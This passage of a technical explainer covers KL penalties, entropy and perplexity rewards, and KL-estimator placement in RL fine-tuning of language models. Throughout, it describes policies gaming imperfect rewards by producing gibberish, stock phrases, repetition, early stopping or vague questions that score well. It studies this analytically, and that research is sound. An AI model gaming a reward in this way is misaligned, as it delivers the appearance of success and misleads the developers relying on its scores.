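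With the entropy term but not the likelihood term, the optimal policy is e^(r(y)/β) / Σ e^(r/β), which does not depend on the reference model. At β = 0.5, it gives A a probability of 0.20, B 0.07, C 0.20 and D 0.53. The KL penalty with the same coefficient limits D to 0.0005. An entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty towards a uniform distribution, under which D is as likely as any other response.

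The problem is much worse in real text, where most strings are gibberish. The sentiment policy wrote 24 tokens at a time from a vocabulary of 50,257, which allows about e^260 different continuations. Ziegler and colleagues tried replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus with a target of 30 nats. The policy earned just as much reward by shuffling words such as "instantly", "tightly" and "Liam", so its output was more varied but still gibberish.

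Adding an entropy bonus on top of the KL penalty also weakens the reference model's influence. If the bonus has weight η, GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimum is proportional to

π_ref(y)^(β/(β+η)) × e^(r(y)/(β+η))

The exponent on π_ref is below 1, which flattens the reference distribution and makes its rare responses more likely. With β = η = 0.5, D's share is 0.013, about 26 times its share under the KL penalty alone, even though the reward has less weight in this optimum.

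### A reward that changes with the policy

One can write the penalty as part of the reward:

r′(y) = r(y) − β log [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

Unlike an ordinary reward with a bonus, this quantity changes with how often the policy gives the response, because it contains the policy's own probability. When training starts from the reference model, the logarithm is zero for every response, so D is worth the full 1.5 at first. With β = 0.1, D would be worth only 0.65 if its share grew to a half.

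Under the KL penalty, each response is worth less as its share grows, which is why the optimum spreads its probability instead of putting it all on D. At the optimum for β = 0.1, all four are worth the same:

- A: 1.0 − 0.114 = 0.886
- B: 0.5 + 0.386 = 0.886
- C: 1.0 − 0.114 = 0.886
- D: 1.5 − 0.614 = 0.886

Response B receives a bonus because the policy generates it much less often than the reference model does. At the optimum, every response has the same reward after the KL term, so moving a little probability from one response to another gains nothing. This shared value is β log Z, which is also the highest score the objective can reach.

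The theory of potential-based shaping deals with bonuses that are fixed for each step, so it does not cover the whole KL penalty. The likelihood part of the penalty is fixed because the reference model does not change, but the entropy part has to be recalculated as the policy changes.

### Is this Bayesian inference?

Bayes' theorem says how to update a prior belief on new evidence: multiply each prior probability by the likelihood of the evidence, then rescale so that the results add up to 1. The formula for π\* has the same shape. Korbak and colleagues conclude from this that reinforcement learning is the wrong way to think about fine-tuning language models. Their argument runs as follows:

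1. Maximising the reward alone makes a language model collapse onto its highest-reward responses, even if the reward is perfect.
2. With the KL penalty, the optimum is π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z.
3. This is a Bayesian posterior, with the reference model as the prior and e^(r/β) as the likelihood.
4. Maximising the penalised objective is the same as minimising the policy's divergence from that posterior, a procedure known as variational inference.
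5. Reward maximisation without this divergence leads to degenerate text, while some methods that minimise a divergence without being reinforcement learning work well.
6. The divergence therefore explains the success, and calling the method reinforcement learning only redescribes it.

The second and fourth steps are the algebra already given. For the third, Korbak and colleagues assume all rewards are at or below zero and introduce an event whose probability, given a response, is e^r. This is natural for some rewards, such as the log-probability that a text is inoffensive. With that reward and β = 1, the posterior describes what the reference model writes when its text is inoffensive.

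For other rewards, the event is only an interpretation of the formula. Subtracting 1.5 from every reward in the example leaves π\* unchanged and makes the likelihoods at β = 0.1 1 for D and 0.0067 for A, so the scorer's mistake counts as strong evidence for gibberish. Halving β squares every likelihood, as if the same evidence were counted twice, and Bayes' theorem doesn't determine which β is right. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account gives little guidance on such settings and does not yet explain why, in one large experiment, reward rose roughly with the square root of the KL.

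The last step is the weakest. The fifth premise rests partly on Generative Distributional Control, a method that fits a model to a chosen target distribution and performs comparably to penalised reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that reward maximisation alone is not enough, but the reward still matters because it helps define the target. Penalised reward maximisation and fitting a target distribution also describe the same optimum, so we cannot use that optimum to reject either description.

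Critics in an online discussion of the argument objected to the first premise, arguing that one often wants the single best response, just as someone in a maze wants the shortest path rather than a random choice among several short ones. If a user needs ten different attempts, designers can reward each attempt for succeeding where the previous ones failed. On this view, the reward should account for variety, and keeping the model close to the original is a temporary substitute for a reward that specifies what one wants.

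Defenders answered that the reward may never be good enough for this. Scoring only text that resembles the reference model's output is easier for a reward model than scoring every possible string. Some also wanted a model that predicts text well, and the natural goal for such a model is a reweighted version of the original distribution.

In the four-response example, the critics have the better case if D is left out, and the defenders do if it is included. So the disagreement depends largely on how much one trusts the reward and what the samples are for, and calling the optimum a posterior doesn't answer either question.

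The Bayesian reading is useful in practice because it separates the choice of target from the attempt to reach it. We can sample from π\* without any training by drawing responses from the reference model and keeping each with probability e^((r − 1.5)/β), where 1.5 is the highest reward. At β = 0.1, this keeps about one response in 465, and about 5% of those kept are gibberish. Better training could not remove this gibberish, because it is part of the target. To remove it, a developer would have to change the reward, the reference model or β.

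### Reversing the divergence

The forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages over the reference model's responses instead of the policy's. As a penalty it has a different optimum, which GX-Chen and colleagues derive as

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. This assumes that the reference model gives some probability to a response with the highest reward. Λ has no general closed formula, but it is easy to find numerically.

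For the four responses at β = 0.5, Λ is 1.50014, and the forward penalty gives shares of 0.20 for A, 0.35 for B, 0.10 for C and 0.35 for D. The reverse penalty with the same coefficient gave D only 0.0005. The forward penalty becomes very large if the policy stops producing a response that the reference model often writes, so the policy still produces B. A large increase in D barely changes the penalty, because the penalty is an average over the reference model's responses, and only one in ten thousand of those is D.

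Equal coefficients don't make the two penalties equally strong, so a fairer comparison holds D's share fixed. Raising the forward coefficient to 1 lowers D's share to about 0.0005 and gives an average true reward of 0.71, compared with 0.77 under the reverse penalty at β = 0.5. In this example, the reverse penalty is better at keeping out rare gibberish while still allowing improvement.

Developers sometimes choose the forward KL because it has a reputation for covering every kind of response in a distribution. GX-Chen and colleagues trace this reputation to cases where a simple distribution, such as a single bell curve, has to approximate a complicated one. If the policy is flexible enough to match a fixed target exactly, minimising the KL in either direction gives the same distribution. Generative Distributional Control uses the forward KL to fit a target chosen in advance. Using the forward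 KL as a penalty alongside a reward changes the target, and GX-Chen and colleagues prove that for rewards in general this is not equivalent to minimising a forward KL from any fixed distribution.

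## Perplexity and likelihood terms: rewarding predictable text

Some developers have used the likelihood half of the KL penalty without the entropy half, usually calling it a fluency reward. The optimal policy then generally produces a single response, which depends on the weight of the reward and how the developer measures predictability.

### Four measures and their effect on length

Let p_t be the probability that a fixed language model gives to the t-th token of a text, given the tokens before it, and let T be the number of tokens. The language model can be the reference model or a separate one trained on the kind of text the developer wants. The main measures are:

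- summed log-probability: Σ log p_t
- average log-probability: (1/T) Σ log p_t
- negative perplexity: −exp(−(1/T) Σ log p_t)
- summed raw probability: Σ p_t

Four invented texts show how differently these treat length. The end token counts as a token.

| Text | Token probabilities | Summed log | Average log | Negative perplexity | Summed raw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 0.5 four times | −2.77 | −0.69 | −2.00 | 2.00 |
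| Plain with filler | 0.5 four times, 0.9 four times | −3.19 | −0.40 | −1.49 | 5.60 |
| With a rare name | 0.5 three times, 0.001 once | −8.99 | −2.25 | −9.46 | 1.50 |
| Empty (end token only) | 0.1 | −2.30 | −2.30 | −10.00 | 0.10 |

A token's log-probability is never above zero, so adding tokens can't raise a text's total log-probability. The empty text has the highest total in this example, even though the model produces it only one time in ten.

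The average has the opposite weakness. Adding four easy tokens raises it from −0.69 to −0.40, so a policy can increase its reward with stock phrases. Repetition also raises the reward, because once a phrase has appeared several times, a language model usually gives it a high probability of appearing again.

Negative perplexity ranks texts in the same order as average log-probability, but the gaps between them differ. The rare name lowers the reward by 1.6 with the average and by 7.5 with negative perplexity. Perplexity has no upper limit, so one unusual name can outweigh the task reward. Summing raw probabilities penalises unlikely tokens much less, since no token can lose more than 1, but every token adds something, so longer texts tend to score higher.

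### A single best response

With the summed log-probability as the bonus, the objective is

J(π) = E[r(y) + β log π_ref(y)]

Each response has a fixed score, so the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, as it does with the task reward alone.

In the four-response example, as before, the gibberish D wins when β is below about 0.066, the ordinary correct answer A wins from there to about 0.40, and the mediocre B wins above that. C never wins because it earns the same reward as A but is half as likely under the reference model.

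The optimal policy under a KL penalty is proportional to π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β), which equals e^((r(y) + β log π_ref(y))/β). Its most probable response is therefore the one that maximizes r(y) + β log π_ref(y), the reward plus the likelihood bonus. The optimal policy under the likelihood bonus puts all its probability on that response.

| β | KL penalty: A / B / C / D | Average true reward | Likelihood bonus | True reward |
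| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.36 / 0.46 / 0.18 / 0.0005 | 0.77 | always B | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.63 / 0.015 / 0.31 / 0.05 | 0.95 | always A | 1.0 |
| 0.05 | 0.08 / 0.00001 / 0.04 / 0.88 | 0.12 | always D | 0 |

At β = 0.1 the bonus does better than the penalty because it removes the remaining gibberish. But the bonus is much more sensitive to a badly chosen β. Lowering β from 0.07 to 0.06 switches the policy from always correct to always gibberish, while the KL optimum changes gradually.

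A developer can also choose a setting between the KL penalty and the likelihood bonus alone by adding an entropy bonus with weight η to the likelihood bonus. The optimum is then proportional to π_ref(y)^(β/η) e^(r(y)/η). Setting η equal to β gives the KL penalty, and as η approaches zero the policy concentrates on one response. With β = 0.1 and η = 0.05, the optimal policy produces A with probability about 0.80, C with 0.20 and D with 0.004. It keeps two correct answers and produces gibberish less than a tenth as often as it would under the KL penalty with the same β.

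### Why the most probable text is unlike ordinary text

Without a task reward, the likelihood bonus would select the reference model's single most probable text, which usually isn't especially good writing. In the toy language, for example, the skewed model gives "red" a probability of 0.8 at every position, so its most probable text is "red" repeated.

The most probable text of 100 words is "red" 100 times, which has a perplexity of 1.25 and about a one in five billion chance of being produced. A typical text contains around 20 words other than "red" and has a perplexity of about 1.9. Any particular typical text is less probable than the all-red one, but there are vastly more of them. So even a perfect model of a language gives its highest probability to a text that hardly ever occurs.

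Real models also make errors. Pang and He (2020), in *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations*, explain that supervised training requires a model to give some probability to all the human-written text in its training data, so an imperfect model also gives a lot of probability to poor text. They cite several studies in which high-likelihood outputs were degenerate, including two in which searching for the most probable output produced empty text. In the table of invented texts, the summed log-probability also favors stopping early.

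Human writing is often less predictable than machine writing, even when readers prefer the human writing. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Unsupervised Controlled Text Generation* (Upadhyay, Sudhakar and Maheswaran, 2022) compared its system with people on two rewriting tasks: reversing the sentiment of restaurant and business reviews, and making sentences more or less formal. The paper used GPT-2 to measure perplexity, and raters scored fluency from 1 to 5.

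| Task and writer | Perplexity | Human fluency rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment, people | 57.7 | 4.61 |
| Sentiment, system | 40.5 | 4.24 |
| Formality, people | 91.9 | 4.42 |
| Formality, system | 27.9 | 4.10 |

On the formality task, an older system had a perplexity of 321 and a fluency rating of 3.87, while another had a perplexity of 147 and a rating of 3.21. Perplexity is still useful for identifying very bad text, but continuing to lower it doesn't bring text closer to what people write.

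### Perplexity rewards for writing questions

Researchers tested perplexity rewards most thoroughly on question generation, in which a model reads a passage and writes a question about it. In *Machine Comprehension by Text-to-Text Neural Question Generation* (2017), Yuan, Wang and colleagues trained a language model on more than 80,000 human-written questions and used negative perplexity under that model as a reward. They also tried rewarding questions that a question-answering system could answer correctly.

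The perplexity reward lowered average perplexity from 175.7 to 155.6. The answering system's score fell from 65.3 to 61.1, and overlap with human questions also fell slightly. Some of the most predictable questions were vague or circular, such as "what is an example of a theory that can be solved in theory?" That question had a perplexity of 38, far below the average of 87.7 for human questions, and the answering system scored zero on it.

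The answerability reward had the opposite effect, raising the answering system's score to 74.2 and perplexity to 300.9. The trained model often put the question word at the end, as in "southern california is famous for what?" This word order resembles the wording of the passage and makes the answer easier for the system to find. Yuan and colleagues combined the two rewards to get a compromise, but they had no human ratings to show whether the questions were better.

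Hosking and Riedel (2019) repeated the approach in *Evaluating Rewards for Question Generation Models* and collected human ratings, with three workers rating each of 300 questions from 1 to 5. Combining the perplexity and answerability rewards improved both automatic scores, but the fluency rating fell from 3.34 to 3.05 and relevance from 3.12 to 2.75. Questions written by people scored 4.67 for fluency and 4.72 for relevance. In one example, the model trained on the perplexity reward alone repeated "according to the writings of the church 's founders" in a loop.

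The raters did not assess the model trained on perplexity alone, so the fall in fluency could be partly or wholly due to the answerability reward. The perplexity score's correlation with the fluency ratings, only 0.355, is more direct evidence against it. The score separated the worst questions from the rest but did not distinguish acceptable questions from good ones. Hosking and Riedel therefore suggest generating many questions and using the scores to filter or rank them, so that the model cannot learn to exploit the scores.

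In *Exploring Question-Specific Rewards for Generating Deep Questions*, Xie, Pan and colleagues (2020) used human raters to test a perplexity reward on its own. Fluency rose from 3.98 to 4.07 on a five-point scale, while the share of questions raters judged answerable fell from 67% to 61%. The questions also got shorter, from 1.44 times the length of human questions to 1.14 times. Here the shortening was probably an improvement, because the original model's questions were too long.

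A reward for relevance to the passage improved fluency more than the fluency reward did. It raised the fluency rating to 4.24 and answerability to 70%. Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to how well each reward matched human judgments. The language model behind the fluency reward in effect penalised rare names instead of repetition. "Kenji Mizoguchi was born in what year? Kenji Mizoguchi" received a low reward, while the same mistake with "Dan Smith" received a high one.

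All three projects continued supervised training on human questions alongside reinforcement learning. This probably kept the models from collapsing completely, so the experiments show what a perplexity reward adds to supervised training, not what it would do alone.

### Limiting what the reward can change

Upadhyay and colleagues used raw token probabilities in the reward for their rewriting system. Each token's reward combined its probability under a language model (weight 0.5) with rewards for matching the target style (weight 2) and keeping the original content (weight 1). They set the discount factor to zero, so a token received no credit for the tokens after it. Adding predictable words at the end therefore could not increase the reward for earlier words, whereas it would if the policy were maximising a sum over the whole text.

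Raters gave the trained systems much higher fluency scores in most comparisons. Starting from the best initial model, fluency rose from 3.87 to 4.64 on reviews and from 3.17 to 4.40 on formality. But when training started from a model that copied its input, fluency on reviews fell from 4.67 to 3.52. Copied sentences are fluent because people wrote them, and the model had to change them to earn the style reward. Upadhyay and colleagues did not test the system without the fluency reward, so we don't know how much that reward contributed to the gains.

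Pang and He used a more restrictive method that applies the reward only to human-written text. For each token, their algorithm multiplies the usual supervised update by the policy's current probability of that token and by a return, the sum of the rewards for that token and the next few. They tried two rewards, the token's log-probability and its raw probability under a supervised model. With log-probability, one very unlikely token sharply lowers the return, while with raw probability the other tokens still add to it.

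The policy cannot gain reward by generating repetitive text or stopping early, because the algorithm never scores the policy's own output. Pang and He say that these rewards are unsuitable for training on the model's own samples because they do not reliably separate good text from bad across all possible outputs.

On question generation, supervised training reached a BLEU score of 14.23. Giving every human example the same reward raised this to 14.96, so weighting by the policy's own probabilities helped even when the reward was constant. Using log-probability as the reward gave 15.93, and using raw probability gave 16.10. With a stronger pretrained model, raters preferred questions from the raw-probability version in 38% of comparisons and those from supervised training in 28.5%, with the rest tied. Raters also preferred the raw-probability version more often than supervised training on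 two summarisation datasets, where they judged closeness in meaning to a human summary.

This method still narrows the distribution. The stronger model's perplexity on held-out human questions rose from 5.96 to 7.67 because training favored the easier human examples and lowered the probability of the others. Pang and He accept this for tasks where one good output is enough, but warn that the method may not suit creative writing.

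A recent design for diffusion language models limits the reward in another way. These models start with a sequence of masked tokens and fill them in over several steps, instead of writing from left to right. Zhou and Van de Cruys (2026), in *Guidance Is Not a Hyperparameter*, kept an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model frozen and trained a small network to choose how strongly the prompt should influence each stage of generation. Their fluency reward is

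1 − clip((perplexity − 1) / (maximum − 1), 0, 1)

where "clip" limits the result to the range from 0 to 1. With a maximum of 120, a perplexity of 60 earns about 0.50, and anything above 120 earns zero. A rare name can therefore cost at most 1, but the reward can no longer distinguish bad text from terrible text once both exceed the maximum.

In the task of including ten given keywords in a sentence, the trained schedule succeeded 74.6% of the time, compared with 71.4% for the best fixed setting, and perplexity fell from 61.3 to 56.2. In shortening sentences to a target length, success rose from 76.0% to 92.8% and perplexity fell from 301.9 to 205.6. Giving more weight to the constraint improved control but raised perplexity. One output still repeated a word ("the bill bill"). These results don't show that readers would find the text more fluent, because the same GPT-2 perplexity was used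 as both the reward and the measure of fluency, and no people rated the text.

### Rewarding surprising responses

In mathematics, developers sometimes want less predictability during training, because a model that always tries the same approach may never find a better one. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, therefore reversed the sign and rewarded responses with low probability. Their bonus is the average negative log-probability per token, computed under the policy being trained instead of a fixed reference model:

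B(y) = −(1/T) Σ log π(y_t | x, y₁ … y_{t−1})

Because the bonus is computed from the policy's own probabilities, it shrinks as a response becomes common. A bonus for text with low probability under a fixed model would favour gibberish permanently. Without the division by length, the average of the bonus over the policy's samples equals the policy's entropy, so the method is closely related to an entropy bonus. Dai and colleagues contrast it with the usual token-level entropy bonus, which has the same value whichever token the policy samples, while theirs is larger for unlikely tokens than for likely ones.

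Rare gibberish would still earn a large bonus, so they cap it in proportion to the task reward r:

r + ω min(|r|/κ, αB)

α scales the bonus, κ sets the cap, and ω is a weight that falls during training. Suppose correct answers earn 1, wrong answers earn −1, κ is 4 and ω is 1. A surprising correct answer can then earn at most 1.25, and a surprising wrong one at most −0.75. No amount of novelty can make a wrong answer worth more than a correct one. Among wrong answers, those in which the model was most confident receive the lowest reward.

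Dai and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO and tested it on four mathematics benchmarks. The bonus raised average accuracy from 48.2% to 50.6%. On one competition benchmark, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts was correct rose from 41.9% to 48.5%. The gain depended on removing the bonus later in training. With a constant weight, average accuracy stayed at 48.2%. The best schedule kept the bonus strong at first and then cut it abruptly.

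The bonus also changed how well confidence matched correctness. Early in ordinary GRPO training, correct responses had lower perplexity than incorrect ones, but this gap eventually disappeared. With the bonus, the gap lasted throughout training. The usual reward for low perplexity would instead raise the score of confident wrong answers, making it a poor fit for tasks where the model needs to keep exploring.

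### Rewarding the probability of a known answer

Another group of methods uses likelihood for a different purpose, to reward reasoning that makes a known correct answer more probable. The model writes its reasoning z in response to a prompt x, and the training program then calculates how probable the correct answer a\* would be after that reasoning. *GeneralThinker* (2026) replaces the model's own final answer with the correct one and adds up the log-probabilities of the correct answer's tokens. This reward replaces or supplements the verifiable reward, so the model can be rewarded for such reasoning even when its own answer is wrong.

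Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, compared the main versions:

- VeriFree rewards the probability of the whole answer, π(a\* | x, z).
- A method similar to RLPR rewards the average probability of the answer's tokens.
- The log-probability reward is log π(a\* | x, z), either summed or divided by the answer's length.
- JEPO takes the log of the average answer probability over several samples of reasoning.

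VeriFree's reward is the probability that a sampled answer would exactly match the known one. Its expected value is therefore the same as that of a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, but it has less random variation.

Here, unlike before, the policy can't choose the answer, so it can't gain by shortening or padding it. Dividing the log-probability by the answer's length only changes how much each prompt counts in training. But the probability of a long answer is tiny. If each of 100 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of 0.00003. Raising every token's probability to 0.95 increases this to only 0.006, a negligible gain in VeriFree's reward, while the log-probability rises from −10.5 to −5.1.

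Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that all the likelihood rewards did about as well as, or slightly better than, ordinary correctness rewards on mathematics with short answers. On long answers without an automatic checker, VeriFree's reward produced almost no learning, while the log-probability reward performed about as well as supervised training.

With the log-probability reward, however, the written reasoning became shorter at first in every setting. It recovered on mathematics but stayed very short on tasks with long answers, where the model was mostly learning to produce the answer directly. This can happen partly because the policy itself supplies the answer's probability, so one part of the gradient update favours useful reasoning and another trains the model on the correct answer, as supervised training does. Adding a length reward or a KL penalty preserved the reasoning but lowered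 performance.

None of these rewards measures whether the reasoning is fluent. A garbled set of notes receives the same reward as a clear explanation if both make the correct answer equally likely, so a developer who wants readable reasoning needs another way to encourage it.

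## How the KL penalty is computed, and when training follows a different objective

The formula for π\* assumes that training maximises E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref). Training programs cannot compute that divergence exactly, so they estimate it from sampled responses. Some common estimators measure the divergence accurately but, depending on where the developer puts them in the training code, apply a different penalty or none at all.

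### Estimating the divergence from sampled tokens

The KL divergence is a sum over every possible response, which is far too many terms to add up. It can be split up by token:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[ Σ KL_t ]

KL_t compares the two models' distributions over the next token at position t, and the average runs over responses that the policy generates. Each KL_t is a sum over the vocabulary. A program can calculate this sum, but as Zhang and Ba point out in *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026), it then has to store both models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position, which takes a lot of memory. Most programs therefore keep only each model's probability for the token that the policy picked.

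Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, describes three estimates that need nothing more. Let w be the reference model's probability for the sampled token divided by the policy's. Then

- k1 = −log w
- k2 = ½ (log w)²
- k3 = w − 1 − log w

k1 is the quantity that the KL divergence averages, so its own average is correct. Single values of k1 vary a lot, though, and k1 is negative whenever the reference model gives the token more probability than the policy does. k3 adds w − 1, which averages to zero over the policy's samples because Σ π × (π_ref/π) = Σ π_ref = 1. This leaves the average unchanged and usually reduces the variation. k3 is also never negative, since log w is never larger than w − 1.

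Suppose there are only two tokens. The policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and the reference model gives them 0.1 and 0.9.

| Estimate | Token 1 | Token 2 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| k1 | 1.609 | −0.588 | 0.511 |
| k2 | 1.295 | 0.173 | 0.734 |
| k3 | 0.809 | 0.212 | 0.511 |

The true divergence is 0.511. k1 and k3 both average to it, but k3's two values are much closer together. In Schulman's test on two normal distributions with a true KL of 0.005, k1's standard deviation was 20 times the true value and k3's was 1.42 times. k2 did about as well as k3 there, but its average was 25% off when the true KL was 0.5.

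Schulman concluded that k3 looked like a strictly better estimator than k2. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) reply in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* that k3's variance can be infinite when the policy has almost stopped producing outputs that the reference model often produces. They also think accuracy is the wrong test for a penalty, because training uses the penalty's gradient, not its value.

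### In the reward or in the loss

PPO-style training subtracts β times the KL estimate from the reward and treats the estimate as a constant, like the rest of the reward, when computing gradients. GRPO instead adds β times the estimate to the loss, the quantity that training minimises, so the software differentiates the estimate automatically.

The difference matters because the correct gradient has two parts. For any estimate k whose average is the KL divergence, the product rule gives

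∇KL = E[k ∇ log π] + E[∇k]

Changing the model's parameters changes how often it samples each token, which contributes E[k ∇ log π] to the gradient of the expected KL estimate. It also changes the value of the estimate k for a given token, which contributes E[∇k]. Training includes only the first term when the estimate is in the reward and only the second when it is in the loss.

Start with k1 and a single token choice. The reference model is frozen, so the derivative of log π − log π_ref is just ∇ log π. Its average is

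Σ π ∇ log π = Σ ∇π = ∇(Σ π) = ∇1 = 0

In the loss, then, k1 has no effect on average. The reference model has dropped out of the calculation altogether, and only noise remains. Since E[∇k] is zero for k1, the other part must be the whole gradient, so k1 in the reward is correct:

∇KL = E[log(π/π_ref) ∇ log π]

Differentiating k2 gives the same expression, log(π/π_ref) ∇ log π. k2 is a biased estimate of the divergence, but it has the right gradient when used in the loss. Liu and colleagues prove that k2 in the loss is equivalent to k1 in the reward when training is on-policy, meaning the current policy generated the samples.

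The derivative of k3 is (1 − w) ∇ log π. The 1 averages out, as before, and the rest is

−Σ π (π_ref/π) ∇ log π = −Σ π_ref ∇ log π = ∇KL(π_ref ‖ π)

This is the gradient of the forward KL. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) calls this effect incidental because it comes entirely from the w − 1 term that Schulman added to reduce noise. Adding 2(w − 1) instead would still estimate the same divergence but double the gradient.

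The two-token example confirms this. Suppose the policy has one adjustable score, the log-odds of token 1. A small increase in this score raises the log-probability of token 1 by half the increase and lowers that of token 2 by the same amount. With k1 in the reward, the gradient is 0.5 × 1.609 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (−0.588) × (−0.5) = 0.549, which is the correct KL gradient. Because it is positive, the penalty lowers the probability of token 1 towards the reference model's 0.1.

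| Estimate | Gradient when in the reward | Gradient when in the loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| k1 | 0.549 | 0 |
| k2 | 0.281 | 0.549 |
| k3 | 0.149 | 0.400 |

k3 does worst in the reward, because it is never negative. The policy should pick token 2 more often, and k1 encourages this with a value of −0.588, which becomes a bonus once the program subtracts it. k3 instead charges 0.212 for picking token 2. At equal probabilities the larger charge on token 1 outweighs this. But if the policy has moved to picking token 1 90% of the time, k3 is 1.31 for token 1 and 5.80 for token 2, and the gradient becomes −0.40. The penalty now drives the policy further from the reference model.

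### The weak and the explosive side of k3

With k3 in the loss, the factor multiplying ∇ log π is 1 − w, where the correct factor is −log w. The two are nearly equal when the policy is close to the reference model. But if the policy gives a token probability 0.5 and the reference model gives it 0.0001, the correct factor is 8.5, while k3's is 0.9998 and can never exceed 1. The penalty is therefore weak against text that the reference model would hardly ever write, which a fluency term is supposed to prevent.

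When the policy gives a token much less probability than the reference model does, k3's factor is far too large in magnitude. For a token with probability 0.001 under the policy and 0.5 under the reference model, the correct factor is −6.2 and k3's is −499. DeepSeek-AI (2025) argues in *DeepSeek-V3.2* that such unbounded factors produce noisy updates, which gradually lower the quality of the model's samples and make training unstable.

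DeepSeek's correction multiplies k3 by the ratio of the current policy's probability to that of the policy that generated the sample. When the two policies are identical, the ratio equals 1 but its derivative is still nonzero, and this adds the missing term E[k ∇ log π] to the gradient. In the two-token example, the two parts of the gradient are 0.400 and 0.149, which sum to 0.549. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) gets the same on-policy result by reporting k3's value while using k2's gradient.

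Computing k3 once for a whole response makes the overreaction far worse. If the policy's log-probability for a response is 20 below the reference model's, k3 includes the term e^20, or about 485 million. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) switches to k2 because k2 grows only with the square of the difference in log-probability.

### One token or the whole response

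Earlier tokens in a response affect which tokens the policy generates later, so the gradient of the whole-response KL weights each token's ∇ log π by its own log-ratio plus those of all later tokens. A loss that sums separate KL estimates for each token uses only that token's own log-ratio as the weight.

For example, suppose the log-ratios in a three-token response are 0.1, 1.5 and 0.5. The whole-response gradient weights the first token by their sum, 2.1, because choosing that token led to a continuation where the policy differs a lot from the reference model. The per-token loss weights it by its own log-ratio, 0.1. Tang and Munos call the resulting gradient partial at best. Liu and colleagues treat the response as one action when they equate k2 with k1, so their result does not extend to k2 summed over tokens.

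Token-level k3 is even further from a standard objective. It pulls each of the policy's next-token distributions towards the reference model's, as a forward KL would, but does so along responses sampled from the policy. The forward KL between whole responses would use responses sampled from the reference model.

How much this matters depends on how far the policy has moved. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics problems with β = 0.001. Using token-level k3 in the loss gave about the same reward for a given KL as using the correct gradient. They suggest this is because the two directions of the divergence nearly agree when it is small.

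They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising only the KL divergence, starting from a large gap. Training with k3 made little progress. The correct token-level gradient reduced the divergence, and the whole-response gradient reduced it faster.

Closer control of the KL divergence does not always make a better model. Zhang and Ba recommend the token-level penalty for long reasoning with reliable rewards, and report that the whole-response version did not help in that setting. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search engine, GRPO averaged 31.2% over seven test sets, while WARP, an earlier method with a whole-response penalty, averaged 10.6%. The penalty may not explain the whole gap, because WARP is a separate method.

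Their other comparisons are more controlled. With a slowly updated average of the policy as the reference model, GRPO's k3 term gave 34.8%. Computing the forward KL exactly for the 32 most likely tokens, and sampling only for the rest, raised this to 42.3%. k3 in the loss already has a forward-KL gradient at each token, so most of this gain probably comes from a less noisy estimate. The reverse KL, computed the same way, gave 36.4%, and reached 42.5% only with an extra term that spreads probability towards less likely tokens. A developer may therefore have good reason to deliberately choose the forward KL at the token level.

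### What happens in training

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested k1 and k3 in both places. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on-policy on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a set of competition questions. They rewarded correct answers and set β to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1.

| Setting | Gradient of the whole-response KL | Training |
| --- | --- | --- |
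| k1 in the reward | correct | stable |
| k1 in the loss | zero on average | unstable at several values of β |
| k3 in the reward | wrong | partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 in the loss | wrong, resembles a token-level forward KL | stable |

With k1 in the loss, Llama was unstable at every β except 0.1. Qwen was more stable and trained normally at 0.05, but not at 1 (the paper is inconsistent about 0.1). The gradient of the k1 term averages to zero, but β multiplies its noise, which can still destabilize training. However, when Liu and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with k1 in the loss and β = 0.5, the runs were almost indistinguishable from runs with no penalty. In the same experiments, k2 in the loss kept the policy closer to the reference model than k3 did and gave steadier rewards.

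Training was stable with both k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss, but k1 in the reward produced better models. At β = 0.05, Qwen scored 6.21% higher on mathematics with k1 in the reward than with k3 in the loss, and 19.06% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. These are relative gains, so 6.21% would take a score of 50% to about 53%. Llama gained more on mathematics (15.94%) than on the science questions (3.65%). The correct gradient therefore helped both models, but there is no consistent evidence that it helps more outside the training domain.

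The same β can produce penalties of different strengths, and performance fell as β rose, so some of the gap could come from a difference in penalty strength. A further test makes it less likely that this explains the whole gap. Shah and colleagues put k3 in both the reward and the loss, which restores the correct gradient, and trained Qwen for 150 steps at β = 0.1. This also beat k3 in the loss alone. They could not say why the correct gradient generalised better. The policies trained with k1 in the reward had lower entropy and had moved further from the reference model in forward KL, but neither difference explains the higher scores.

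Large training runs are often asynchronous, meaning that some machines generate responses with an older copy of the policy while others update the current one. Because the samples don't come from the current policy, none of the four settings has an exactly correct gradient. When the penalty is in the reward, PPO's usual ratio between new and old probabilities partly corrects for this mismatch. Liu and colleagues note that programs commonly leave this correction out when the penalty is in the loss.

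Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on Countdown, a number puzzle, at three levels of delay with β = 0.005, and Qwen2.5-7B on MATH at one level. Training was unstable without a penalty, with k1 in the loss, and with k3 in the reward. k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss both stabilised it, so even an imperfect penalty can be useful when the samples are out of date. On MATH, k1 in the reward again gave better final scores on every test.

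### Adjusting β to reach a chosen KL

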